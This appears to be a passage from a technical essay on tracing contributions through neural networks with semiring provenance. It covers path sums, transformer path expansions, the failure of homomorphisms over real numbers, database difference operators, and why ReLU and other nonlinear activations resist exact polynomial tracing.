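Splitting a matrix into a sum of matrices padded with zeros lets each part have its own token. For example, the input vector (3, 1) becomes p∗(3, 0) + q∗(0, 1), where p and q are the tokens for the two inputs. Matrices that don't need tracking get the annotation 1, which includes all the weights if only the inputs matter.

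### A small linear network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output.

- x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1
- h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 5
- h₂ = −x₁ + x₂ = −2
- y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ = 6

Let p and q be the tokens of the inputs x₁ and x₂, and let a and b be the tokens of the hidden units h₁ and h₂. The annotated inputs are p⊗3 and q⊗1. Each hidden unit forms its weighted sum and multiplies the result by its own token:

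h₁ = a∗(p⊗3 + q⊗2) = pa⊗3 + qa⊗2

h₂ = b∗(p⊗(−3) + q⊗1) = pb⊗(−3) + qb⊗1

The output doubles both and adds them:

y = pa⊗6 + pb⊗(−6) + qa⊗4 + qb⊗2.

With every token set to 1, the terms add up to 6, as they should. The next table compares deletions in this expression with reruns of the network. Deleting an item means replacing its value with zero.

| Deleted item | Terms that remain | Their sum | Rerun |
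|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | pa⊗6 + qa⊗4 | 10 | h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0, y = 10 |
| h₁ | pb⊗(−6) + qb⊗2 | −4 | h₁ = 0, h₂ = −2, y = −4 |
| x₁ | qa⊗4 + qb⊗2 | 6 | h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, y = 6 |
| x₂ | pa⊗6 + pb⊗(−6) | 0 | h₁ = 3, h₂ = −3, y = 0 |
| x₁ and h₂ | qa⊗4 | 4 | h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0, y = 4 |

The agreement holds for linear networks of any size because a linear layer only adds annotated values and multiplies them by constants. Setting a token to zero is a homomorphism, so it preserves these operations at every layer, and the result is the same as if the item had been zero from the start.

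A constant c added to a unit (a *bias*) is written as 1⊗c, or with its own token if we want to trace its effect. A hidden unit, like an input, can be replaced by a fixed value other than zero. Writing h₂ as b∗(h₂ + 1⊗1) + 1⊗(−1) replaces it with −1 when b = 0. This adds the terms b⊗2 and 1⊗(−2) to the output, which cancel when b = 1. Setting b = 0 gives 8, the same result as a rerun with h₂ = −1.

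Each term of y corresponds to one route through the network.

| Route | Calculation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 3 · 1 · 2 | pa⊗6 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 3 · (−1) · 2 | pb⊗(−6) |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 1 · 2 · 2 | qa⊗4 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 · 1 · 2 | qb⊗2 |

The annotated output is therefore a *path sum* that keeps the routes separate. Adding the products of weights over all routes from x₂ gives 2·2 + 1·2 = 6, and doing the same for x₁ gives 1·2 + (−1)·2 = 0. Multiplying each path sum by its input's value gives that input's total contribution. In a linear network the path sum is also the gradient, so changing how it combines routes gives other kinds of trace, which a later section covers.

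Existing database software does not perform this calculation. *Aggregation Provenance*, a chapter of ProvSQL's developer documentation, says that in an expression such as SUM(x)*2, the multiplication acts on the plain number and the provenance is lost. It calls this unavoidable because the result is no longer a direct combination of source tuples. For sums, the loss seems avoidable under the semimodule laws, since doubling p⊗3 + q⊗2 gives p⊗6 + q⊗4, which still contains p and q. The second layer of any linear network also multiplies sums by constants, so tracing it in ProvSQL would require support for a step that the theory already allows.

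### Layers that multiply traced values

Exact tracing also works for calculations that multiply traced numbers together. The product of k⊗m and k′⊗m′ is kk′⊗mm′, just as for matrices. A *bilinear layer* uses such products because each of its units multiplies two different weighted sums of the inputs.

Suppose such a unit computes g = h₁h₂ in the running network, which is 5·(−2) = −10. With tokens on the inputs only,

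g = (p⊗3 + q⊗2)(p⊗(−3) + q⊗1) = p²⊗(−9) + pq⊗(−3) + q²⊗2.

Setting p = 0 leaves 2, and a rerun with x₁ = 0 also gives 2·1 = 2. Setting q = 0 leaves −9, which matches 3·(−3). The tokens can take other values too. With p = 2, the expression gives −36 − 6 + 2 = −40. Doubling x₁ to 6 changes the hidden units to 8 and −5, and the layer also returns −40.

The term pq⊗(−3) disappears if either input is deleted. Deleting x₁ alone therefore removes −12 from the output and deleting x₂ alone removes −1, although the whole output is −10. The expression gives the exact result of every deletion, but it doesn't determine how to split the joint term into a score for each input.

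*Linear attention* leaves softmax out of an attention head. For each position in a text, the head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are vectors linear in the position's input. The weight that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key. The head multiplies this weight by j's value and sums the results over all j. Without softmax, the whole calculation consists of sums and products.

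For example, suppose two positions hold the numbers 3 and 1, with tokens p and q, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. The output at the second position is (1·3)·3 + (1·1)·1 = 10, and its annotated value is p²q⊗9 + q³⊗1. The token p is squared because the first position supplies both a key and a value. Deleting the first position leaves an output of 1, and deleting the second leaves 0 because its query is a factor in every term.

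Some versions of linear attention divide by the sum of the weights, which takes them outside the framework because a semiring has no division. *PrIU* has a similar problem when it averages over a batch of training examples. It writes a fraction with an expression in tokens as the denominator, purely as notation, and replaces the denominator with an integer once every token is 0 or 1. That gives the right answer for each chosen deletion, but the fraction itself is not a provenance polynomial.

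### Expanding a transformer into paths

An *attention-only transformer* has attention heads but none of the layers of nonlinear units that usually sit between them. Each position carries a vector, and every head adds its output to the vectors it read instead of replacing them. Ordinary heads use softmax, so the model is not linear. It becomes linear if the attention weights stay fixed at the values from one observed run. (Most transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, and those scaling factors have to stay fixed too.)

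Each head then multiplies the vectors by a fixed matrix. With H₁ for the first head's matrix, H₂ for the second's, and c and d for their tokens, two layers of one head each turn an input x into

(1 + d∗H₂)(1 + c∗H₁)x = x + c∗H₁x + d∗H₂x + cd∗H₂H₁x.

The first 1 in each bracket stands for the part of the vector that bypasses the head. The four terms form the *path expansion* of the transformer: the direct route, the two routes through one head alone, and the route through the first head and then the second.

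Suppose the vector is a single number equal to 1, the first head adds twice its input, and the second head adds three times its input. The number becomes 3 and then 12. If the input has token t, the annotated result is t⊗1 + tc⊗2 + td⊗3 + tcd⊗6. Deleting the first head removes the two terms containing c and leaves 4. Of the 8 removed, 2 came directly from the first head and 6 also passed through the second.

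The expansion is exact for the pattern-preserving ablation described in the previous section. It does not match full ablation, because none of its terms include the changes in later attention weights.

### Many terms, small circuits

Path expansions grow quickly. In a transformer with L layers of n heads each, a route can pass through (1 + n)ᴸ combinations of heads. There are 169 combinations for two layers of 12 heads and about 23 trillion for twelve such layers, before counting the possible starting positions. A plain linear network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 100 million routes but only 30,100 weights.

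Multiplying traced values also makes the polynomial grow, by raising its degree. Each bilinear layer can double the degree, so five in a row can reach degree 32. With 10 inputs, there are about 350 million monomials of that degree.

Storing the trace as a circuit with shared subexpressions avoids most of this growth. In the running example, the circuit for y refers to the stored expressions for h₁ and h₂, and any other output could reuse them. ProvSQL stores annotated totals this way with three kinds of gate: one for a plain value, one that joins a value to its tuple's provenance, and one that collects the joined pairs into a total. A network's circuit needs about one multiplication per weight, so the network with 100 million routes fits in a circuit of tens of thousands of operations.

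That circuit is essentially the network itself with tokens attached. Computing the effect of a new deletion can require evaluating every gate again, which takes about as much computation as rerunning the network. The circuit still takes little storage, but it loses most of the computational saving that made polynomials attractive for deletion.

The expansion stays small when only a few items need tokens, because all other tokens can be set to 1 beforehand. The substitution property guarantees that this does not change the result. If only inputs have tokens, the 100-input network reduces to a list of 100 numbers however many layers it has, and the effect of deleting any group of inputs is found by summing that group's entries. If only k heads of the attention-only transformer have tokens, each input contributes at most 2ᵏ terms, so tracing is practical for a few suspected heads but not for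 all heads at once.

Even much simpler records can become too large to store. *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (2024) discusses systems that record only which input cells affect which output cells. Working this out afterward can take as much computation as running the original program, so most such systems store the links in advance. But uncompressed links between individual cells soon take up too much space. A dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million of them.

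### When contributions cancel

In the running network, suppose the hidden units are of no interest and set a = b = 1. The annotated output becomes

y = p⊗6 + p⊗(−6) + q⊗4 + q⊗2 = p⊗0 + q⊗6 = q⊗6.

The input x₁ has disappeared, although the network uses it twice. This is correct for deletion, because y stays at 6 whatever the value of x₁. A network with a single weight of 6 on x₂ computes the same function, 6x₂, without using x₁. Under the rewriting requirement, the two networks must have the same provenance in terms of their inputs, so x₁ must not appear in either.

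However, x₁ matters to someone debugging the network, because if h₂ fails, y rises to 10, and 6 of that comes from x₁. The expression with all four tokens contains this information, but no substitution into q⊗6 can recover it.

A plain list of sources still includes x₁. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025) describes a prototype for the Python library numpy that attaches to every number a list of the input cells used to compute it. Such a list for y contains both x₁ and x₂, because it is built from the operations regardless of their results. It cannot show that the two contributions of x₁ cancel, or what would happen if h₂ failed.

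In databases, cancellation never makes these two kinds of record differ. A provenance polynomial has no negative coefficients, so adding derivations cannot cancel an existing one. Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, call a semiring *+-positive* if a + b = 0 only when a and b are both 0, and *positive* if, also, a product is 0 only when one of its factors is 0. The map that sends 0 to "false" and everything else to "true" is a homomorphism exactly when the semiring is positive. The Boolean, counting, Viterbi, min-plus, security and provenance polynomial semirings are all positive. The real numbers are not, since 1 + (−1) = 0.

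### Why real numbers cannot be converted afterwards

A network's trace cannot be computed once with real numbers and then converted into a yes-or-no answer, a count of routes or a best route, the way 2r² + rs can in databases. That would require a homomorphism h from the real numbers to the Boolean, counting or Viterbi semiring, and none exists.

Suppose such an h existed. A homomorphism preserves zero, one and addition, so

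h(1) + h(−1) = h(1 + (−1)) = h(0) = 0, with h(1) = 1.

Whatever h(−1) is, the left-hand side cannot be the zero of the new semiring.

| Semiring | h(1) + h(−1) | Its zero |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | true or h(−1), which is true | false |
| Counting | 1 + h(−1), which is at least 1 | 0 |
| Viterbi | max(1, h(−1)), which is 1 | 0 |

The same argument rules out every +-positive semiring in which 0 and 1 differ, including min-plus and security clearances.

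Leaving the numbers alone and substituting only into the tokens does not help either. Let k be an element of a semiring in which k + k = k, such as "true". Then k⊗m = (k + k)⊗m = k⊗m + k⊗m. Adding k⊗(−m) to both sides gives 0 = k⊗m. Every annotated real number becomes zero. Substitution still holds in a formal sense, but the result contains no information. Suciu (2024), in *Different Differences in Semirings*, proves a closely related result: a semiring in which x + x = x has no homomorphism to any ring except the trivial one, where 0 = 1. (A ring is a structure like a semiring in which subtraction is always possible.)

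Negative weights are the main obstacle, but fractional weights are another. If all weights and inputs are non-negative, the map that sends nonzero numbers to "true" and zero to "false" is a homomorphism, so yes-or-no questions can be answered. Counting remains impossible, because h(½) + h(½) would have to equal 1 and no natural number gives 1 when doubled. A homomorphism to the Viterbi semiring exists, but it is useless as a confidence score because it gives every positive number a score of 1. For any positive x, h(x)·h(1/x) must equal 1, and neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be 1.

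One can still compute route counts or best routes by choosing them at the start. Setting every connection in the example network to 1 and evaluating the same circuit over the natural numbers gives two routes from x₁ and two from x₂. But this count describes the wiring and comes from a second computation with different weights. It cannot be determined from the numerical trace of y.

### Keeping positive and negative parts separate

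Suciu examines a construction that avoids cancellation by replacing each number with a pair, one part positive and one negative, so the weight −1 becomes (0, 1). Pairs add part by part and multiply by the rule (u, u′)·(v, v′) = (uv + u′v′, uv′ + u′v), so two negatives make a positive.

In the running network with a = b = 1, x₁ contributes (6, 0) through h₁ and (0, 6) through h₂, for a total of (6, 6), while x₂ contributes (6, 0). Subtracting the second number in each pair from the first still gives the numerical contributions 0 and 6, but the pair for x₁ is not zero. Pairs of non-negative numbers can now be converted into pairs of truth values, which form the four-element semiring that Suciu describes. Its elements mean absent, positive, negative and both. x₁ gets "both", and x₂ gets "positive".

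However, (6, 6) differs from (0, 0), so the running network and the single-weight network for 6x₂ have different annotated outputs, even when only the inputs carry tokens. Treating every pair with equal parts as zero would make the outputs equal, but Suciu shows that this turns the construction into a ring, and into the trivial ring when it starts from truth values. Provenance therefore cannot both depend only on the function and be convertible to truth values.

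### How databases handle difference

The difference operator created a similar conflict in database theory. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) compares three treatments of the operator.

To subtract b from a, *monus*, or truncated subtraction, takes the smallest element c for which b + c is at least a. For counts this is a − b, or 0 if b is larger. Integer coefficients allow negative annotations, so subtraction always works. The third treatment encodes difference as a query with totals. It keeps a tuple, with its original annotation, only if the second table does not contain it. If a tuple occurs 5 times in the first table and 2 times in the second, the three treatments give counts of 3, 3 and 0. If it occurs 2 times in the first and 5 times in the second, they give 0, −3 and 0.

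The next table shows which of the expected identities each treatment preserves.

| Identity | Monus | Integer coefficients | Encoding with totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R − R = ∅ | yes | yes | yes |
| ∅ − R = ∅ | yes | no | yes |
| R ∪ (S − R) = S ∪ (R − S) | yes | no | no |
| R − (S ∪ T) = (R − S) − T | yes | yes | yes |
| R ⋈ (S − T) = (R ⋈ S) − (R ⋈ T) | depends on the semiring | yes | yes |

With monus, the last identity holds for truth values, counts, min-plus costs and provenance polynomials, but fails for security clearances. Suppose a tuple is secret in S and top secret in T, and R contains a matching top-secret tuple. Subtracting T from S first leaves the tuple secret, and joining it with R then makes it top secret. Joining first makes both annotations top secret, so subtracting leaves nothing. A query optimiser that swapped the two steps would therefore change who can see the answer.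 Amsterdamer and colleagues avoid this by annotating each tuple with the full set of clearances that allow access, which makes the annotations larger.

Adding the last identity to the definition of monus would not make optimisation safe in general because, as Suciu proves, no finite list of axioms captures all the identities that hold for counts with monus. Even so, ProvSQL's *semiring evaluation* interface requires every semiring to supply a monus operation.

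In another approach, from logic, Grädel and Tannen give each fact two tokens, x for its truth and x̄ for its falsehood, and set x·x̄ = 0 because no derivation can rely on both. This records when an answer depends on something being absent. A negative weight is different, since h₂ = −x₁ + x₂ uses the value of x₁ rather than its absence.

Integer coefficients, extended to real numbers, are the right model for linear layers. They preserve distributivity, which allows traces to pass through layers, and the identity a − a = 0, which makes deletion exact. The two identities they break matter little here, because a contribution in a network can reasonably be negative. However, the traces can no longer be converted into truth values, counts or confidence scores.

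Monus isn't defined for the real numbers, because any real number can be reached from any other by adding something, so "smallest" has no meaning. It is defined for the non-negative numbers, where it would replace h₂ = 1 − 3 with 0, making y 10 instead of 6. This is the same calculation as applying ReLU to h₂.

The provenance polynomials also have a monus, but substituting values for the variables does not preserve it. The monus works on each monomial separately, so subtracting 3p from q leaves q, which contains no p to reduce. Setting p = q = 1 then gives 1, whereas truncated subtraction of 3 from 1 gives 0.

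## Why nonlinear activations cannot be traced exactly

A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could, so practical networks put nonlinear functions between them. Annotated values no longer give exact results after passing through these functions. ReLU is a simple example of why.

### The running network with ReLU

Adding ReLU to both hidden units of the running network changes its output from 6 to 10:

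- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = ReLU(5) = 5
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(−2) = 0
- y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ = 10

The simplest way to trace this network is with *frozen gates*, which treat each unit's on or off state as fixed at its observed value. Here h₁ is on and h₂ is off. With tokens p and q on the inputs, the annotated value of h₁ is p⊗3 + q⊗2 and that of h₂ is 0. The output is therefore p⊗6 + q⊗4, or 6p + 4q as an ordinary polynomial. The table compares this expression with reruns of the network.

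| Deleted input | h₁ | h₂ | Rerun | 6p + 4q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without x₁, the sum entering h₂ rises from −2 to 1, so the unit switches on and adds 2 to the output. The frozen expression has no term for this addition. It also assigns 6 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, although deleting either input and rerunning the network has the same effect on the output.

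Frozen gates give the correct output for some deletions because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) explains that such a network divides the input space into regions within which the gates don't change. In the running network, one boundary between regions is the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches. Deleting x₂ moves the input from (3, 1) to (3, 0), which is on the same side of that line, but deleting x₁ moves it to (0, 1), on the other side.

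### No polynomial is equal to ReLU

Perhaps some other polynomial would do better than 6p + 4q. As before, tokens can take values other than 0 and 1, so p = 2 doubles x₁. For all natural numbers p and q, the second hidden unit should then have the value max(0, q − 3p). No polynomial has this value everywhere, even with negative and fractional coefficients:

1. Suppose a polynomial P(p, q) equals max(0, q − 3p) for all natural p and q.
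2. Set q = 1. For p = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the maximum is 0, so P(p, 1) is 0 at infinitely many points.
3. A polynomial in one variable that is 0 at infinitely many points is 0 everywhere, so P(0, 1) = 0.
4. But max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, which is a contradiction.

Repeating the second step for every other value of q shows that P would have to be zero everywhere. The same proof works for max(0, 3p − 2q) and for any other unit where one input raises the sum and another lowers it. The network's output, 6p + 4q + 2·max(0, q − 3p), can't be a polynomial either, because subtracting 6p + 4q and halving the result would then give a polynomial equal to the hidden unit.

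Database queries have the same limitation when they compare totals. In an example from Amsterdamer and colleagues, a department's total salary is r₁⊗20 + r₂⊗10, and a query selects the departments whose total is 20. With both employees present, the total is 30 and the department is not in the answer. Deleting the second employee adds the department to the answer, much as deleting x₁ switches h₂ on. The researchers prove that annotated values alone cannot both give such queries their usual results and make them commute with homomorphisms.

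The same problem arises for any other continuous activation function σ that is not a polynomial. For some weights a and b, no polynomial in p and q equals σ(ap + bq) at all natural numbers p and q.

1. Choose the weights 1/N and −1/N, where N is a positive whole number. The polynomial then equals σ((p − q)/N). Adding 1 to both p and q doesn't change this value, so the polynomial depends only on p − q. Therefore σ agrees with some polynomial at every multiple of 1/N.
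2. The polynomial for N and the polynomial for 1 agree at all whole numbers. Since there are infinitely many of these, the two are the same polynomial.
3. So one polynomial gives σ at every fraction, and by continuity it gives σ everywhere.

The proof requires two tokens. With only one, ReLU could be traced exactly, because ReLU(pm) = p·ReLU(m) whenever p is not negative. Squaring can be traced exactly with any number of tokens. For example, squaring the sum in h₂ gives (q − 3p)² = 9p² − 6pq + q², which is 4 with both inputs and 1 without x₁, matching the values from rerunning the network.

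These proofs assume that the expression contains only tokens, numbers, sums and products, that the operations are ordinary arithmetic, and that tokens can take any natural number as a value. Each of the following methods does without at least one of these assumptions.

### Keeping the comparison as a token

ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is negative. *FaCT* (2025), which traces an image classifier's decisions to concepts inside the network, writes ReLU in this way. If A is an annotated value, the factor is a comparison whose result depends on the tokens, so

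ReLU(A) = [A > 0]∗A.

The comparison in brackets is the kind of token that Amsterdamer and colleagues introduced for conditions on totals. The running network has two of them, G₁ = [p⊗3 + q⊗2 > 0] and G₂ = [p⊗(−3) + q⊗1 > 0], and its output is

y = G₁p⊗6 + G₂p⊗(−6) + G₁q⊗4 + G₂q⊗2.

These are the four terms of the linear network, with G₁ and G₂ in place of the hidden-unit tokens a and b. Setting G₁ = 1 and G₂ = 0 gives the frozen-gate expression, while keeping them symbolic gives the right result for every deletion. For example, with p = 0 and q = 1, both comparisons are true and the output is 4 + 2 = 6. The expression also handles scaling. With p = 1 and q = 4, both comparisons are true and the output is 6 − 6 + 16 + 8 = 24, which matches the network's output for inputs of 3 and 4.

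In a deeper network, the second layer's comparisons contain the first layer's. Amsterdamer and colleagues' construction allows this nesting because it treats each comparison as an additional variable and lets either side of a comparison contain other comparisons.

Comparison tokens therefore satisfy composition, substitution and deletion, but not rewriting. For any number A, ReLU(A) − ReLU(−A) equals A. The traced version is ([A > 0] + [−A > 0])∗A, and no rule of the construction reduces it to A. So two networks that compute the same function can have different provenance, even when only the inputs carry tokens.

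Questions about all possible deletions also become hard. Fink, Han and Olteanu, in *Aggregation in Probabilistic Databases via Knowledge Compilation*, note that it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of tuples makes a total equal a given constant. (No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.) Three ReLU units are enough to pose this problem. If s is a total of whole numbers and c is the target, then

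ReLU(s − c + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(s − c − 1)

is 1 when s = c and 0 otherwise. So it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of deletions makes even a network with one hidden layer output 1.

Fink and colleagues make many database cases manageable by splitting an expression into parts that share no tokens. For example, the two terms in ab⊗10 + xy⊗20 are independent. A dense layer cannot be split this way because every unit uses every input.

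### Turning a comparison into an ordinary annotation

SQL has a clause called HAVING that keeps only the groups whose count or total meets a condition. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, replace the comparison token for such a condition with an element of the semiring itself. They need a commutative semiring with a monus, the truncated subtraction described earlier, written ⊖. The calculation has four steps:

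1. List the *possible worlds* of a group, which are all the non-empty selections of its tuples.
2. Keep the worlds in which the condition holds.
3. For each of these, multiply the annotations of the tuples it contains, and multiply the result by 1 ⊖ (the sum of the annotations of the missing tuples).
4. Add up the results.

Suppose a group has three tuples with tokens u, v and w, and the condition is a count of at least 2. Four worlds satisfy the condition, namely the three pairs and the full group. If annotations are Boolean expressions, the pair without w contributes "u and v and not w". The four results add up to "(u and v) or (u and w) or (v and w)", which is true when at least two tuples are present.

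The same steps work for a ReLU gate if the group consists of the inputs and the condition is that their weighted sum is positive. For h₂, the contributions are −3 and 1. Only the world that contains x₂ alone has a positive sum, so G₂ becomes "q and not p". For h₁, every non-empty world qualifies, and G₁ becomes "p or q". The expression for G₂ states the dependence that frozen gates miss. (A unit with a positive bias can be on with no inputs at all, so the empty world must count too, as it does in the researchers' software for totals without groups.)

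The annotation depends on the choice of semiring. For provenance polynomials, 1 ⊖ p is 1, because 1 and p are different monomials. The gate G₂ then has the annotation q, which evaluates to 1 when both inputs are present, even though the unit is off. Sen and colleagues prove that, under their method, a homomorphism commutes with a query if it also preserves monus. Replacing tokens with numbers in a provenance polynomial does not preserve monus.

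Amsterdamer and colleagues had listed provenance polynomials among the semirings in which multiplication distributes over monus (⊖), but computer-checked proofs by Sen and colleagues show that it does not. For example, p ⊖ q = p, so (p + q)(p ⊖ q) is p² + pq, whereas distributing the product first gives (p² + pq) ⊖ (pq + q²) = p².

The obstacle for networks is the number of worlds to list. The researchers tested their method in ProvSQL on 1.6 million objects detected in about 239,000 images, with queries for images that contain at least, or at most, k refrigerators. Tracing took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds whatever the value of k. An equivalent query without HAVING, which joins the table to itself about k times, took up to about 100 times as long. But no group in this test had more than 13 tuples, so there were at most 8,192 worlds to list per group, while a unit with 1,000 inputs has about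 10³⁰¹.

Faster algorithms exist for some conditions. For example, if adding a tuple can never make a condition false, the computation in some semirings requires only the smallest worlds that satisfy it. This shortcut fails with negative weights, since adding x₁ switches h₂ off. The software's special method for totals also reverts to listing every world when some values are negative.

### Tokens that are only present or absent

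The Boolean expressions above treat an input as present or absent and ignore its size. Applying the same restriction to real-valued polynomials gives an exact expression for the whole output. If tokens can only be 0 or 1, then p² = p, and no token needs an exponent. The output of the running network becomes

y = 6p + 6q − 2pq.

This gives 10, 6, 6 and 0 for the four rows of the rerun table. The first two coefficients are the outputs with one input alone. The third is the full output minus the first two, 10 − 6 − 6 = −2. It is negative because x₁ switches off h₂. When x₂ is alone, it adds 6 to the output, and 2 of that 6 passes through h₂.

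For any number of inputs, the coefficient of a set S of tokens is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · (y(T) − y(∅)), summed over all subsets T of S,

where y(T) is the output when only the inputs in T are present. Mathematicians call this calculation the Möbius transform. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, apply it to neural networks and call the coefficients *Harsanyi interactions*, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. Each one acts like a logical "and", because its term disappears if any of its inputs is missing. The output for any selection of inputs is the sum of all the terms within that selection, plus the output when everything is masked. (The Shapley value, a scoring rule that a later section covers, shares each joint term equally among its inputs, so here it gives 5 to both.)

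This expression meets three of the four requirements when the tokens mark inputs. Deletion is exact. Composition holds because ReLU can be applied to an expression by listing its value for every selection of inputs, replacing the negative values with 0, and recalculating the coefficients. For h₂, the value is 0 with neither input, 1 with x₂ alone, −3 with x₁ alone and −2 with both. These values become 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives q − pq. Rewriting also holds, because the coefficients depend only on the network's outputs.

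Substituting values into the expression reproduces the network's output only when the values are 0 or 1. With p = 1 and q = 4, the expression gives 22, but the network returns 24.

The other cost is size, because n inputs can require 2ⁿ terms. One unit is enough for this to happen. A unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on each of n inputs equal to 1 computes

ReLU(1 − p₁ − … − pₙ) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

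since it is on only when every input is absent. Multiplying out the brackets for 20 inputs gives more than a million terms.

A different choice of basic terms can shorten such expressions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) adds "or" interactions, which are active when at least one input in a set is present. The unit above then needs only two terms, a constant 1 minus one "or" interaction. But the expression is no longer unique, because p + q − pq can be written as three "and" terms or one "or" term. Making it unique requires a fixed rule for dividing the output between "and" and "or" terms.

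Trained networks seem to need far fewer than 2ⁿ terms. Ren and colleagues measured the coefficients in several kinds of network for images, tables and three-dimensional shapes, and found that only a small share were large. In three language models, including LLaMA-7B, terms that involved many inputs were close to zero. They also prove that only a few terms can be large if three conditions hold: terms that involve more than a certain number of inputs are zero, the average output rises as more inputs become visible, and that average doesn't fall too sharply when inputs are hidden. The unit with 20 negative weights fails the first two conditions, so the result applies to networks that have learned suitable tasks, but not to ReLU networks in general.

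If most terms are negligible, one can look for the large ones without computing the rest. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for finding joint terms could handle only around 20. One example is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", but the positive effect comes from the two words together.

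SPEX replaces the Möbius transform with a Fourier transform to reduce the effect of noise. A Möbius coefficient for k inputs adds and subtracts 2ᵏ separate outputs, so small errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average over all selections. The network in the running example has Fourier coefficients of 5.5, −2.5, −2.5 and −0.5. These give the same four outputs, but each term now depends on whether an even or odd number of its inputs is present, so it no longer corresponds to their joint use.

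With the settings in the paper, 1,000 inputs require tens of thousands of model runs. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found that about 200 coefficients were often enough to predict outputs for sentiment and image captioning about as well as a much larger set. These short expressions are approximations, judged by their average accuracy over random selections of inputs, so they don't guarantee the result of any particular deletion.

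### ReLU networks in the max-plus semiring

ReLU can be written as a semiring operation in the *max-plus* semiring, the counterpart of min-plus, where "plus" means taking the larger of two numbers and "times" means ordinary addition. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) points out that ReLU(x) is then 0 "plus" x. Polynomials over this semiring are called tropical, and the survey *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) describes their study as an alternative version of algebraic geometry that suits networks with piecewise-linear activations.

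A weight of 2 on an input becomes an exponent, because multiplying x by itself in max-plus gives x + x. Negative weights would need negative exponents, so in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018) collect them in a separate polynomial and subtract it. Ordinary subtraction is division in max-plus, so the network becomes a quotient of two tropical polynomials. They prove that every ReLU network with integer weights has this form and that every such quotient is a ReLU network. The restriction to integers loses little generality, because fractions can approximate any weights, and scaling up the network then removes the denominators. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) states the equivalence without this restriction.

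The running network takes two steps to convert. First, h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) = max(x₁, x₂) − x₁. Substituting this into y gives

y = [2·max(x₁ + 2x₂, 0) + 2·max(x₁, x₂)] − 2x₁.

The part in square brackets is one tropical polynomial and 2x₁ is the other. Multiplying out the first gives max(4x₁ + 4x₂, 2x₁ + 6x₂, 2x₁, 2x₂). Subtracting 2x₁ from each term gives four linear functions, one for each combination of gates, and the output is the largest of them.

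| Gates of h₁, h₂ | Linear function | All inputs | Without x₁ | Without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | 2x₁ + 4x₂ | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| on, on | 6x₂ | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | 2x₂ − 2x₁ | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Largest | | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The winning function identifies which gates are active. With all inputs present, it is 2x₁ + 4x₂, which is the frozen-gate expression. Without x₁, it changes to 6x₂. The gap between the largest value, 10, and the second largest, 6, also shows how far the network is from switching. In networks with negative output weights, the subtraction no longer cancels as simply, and one has to find the winning function in each of the two polynomials.

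This max-plus expression describes the function exactly, and substituting 0 for a deleted input gives the right output. But the semiring framework deletes an input by setting it to the semiring's zero, which in max-plus is −∞. Setting x₁ to −∞ makes the divisor 2x₁ equal to −∞ as well, and dividing by a semiring's zero is undefined. The number 0 is the "one" of max-plus, the annotation for something that is always available. Substituting it removes x₁ from each linear function but keeps that function in the maximum, whereas deleting a tuple also removes every derivation that uses it.

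The expression also does not show how a contribution passed through the network. For example, the linear function 6x₂ does not show that x₁ reached the output along two routes that cancel. The number of linear functions can also be very large. Zhang and colleagues derive a known upper bound on the number of linear pieces. The bound is the product, over all hidden layers, of the number of ways to choose at most d of the layer's units, where d is the number of inputs. The network in the running example has four pieces, which equals the bound. For 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units each, the bound is about 1.8 × 10²⁰.

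### Leaving the function unopened

Database systems sometimes run functions that they cannot analyse at all. In *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues trace multi-step data processing in which some steps are ordinary queries and others call outside code. In one example, a car dealer's program counts the cars in stock and passes the count to a function that calculates a bid. The provenance records which cars entered the count, but for the bid it has only a *black-box node*, labelled with the function's name and connected to all of its inputs.

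A network can have such a node for each activation. With R as an uninterpreted symbol for ReLU, the output is

y = 2·R(p⊗3 + q⊗2) + 2·R(p⊗(−3) + q⊗1).

Setting p = 0 leaves 2·R(q⊗2) + 2·R(q⊗1). Setting q = 1 and then applying ReLU gives 4 + 2 = 6, the correct output. This method works for any activation, and for softmax too, because it applies the function only after the tokens have values. But the expression just restates the network, so finding the effect of a deletion requires evaluating the whole expression. Comparison tokens at least separate the output into routes and show which inputs control each gate.

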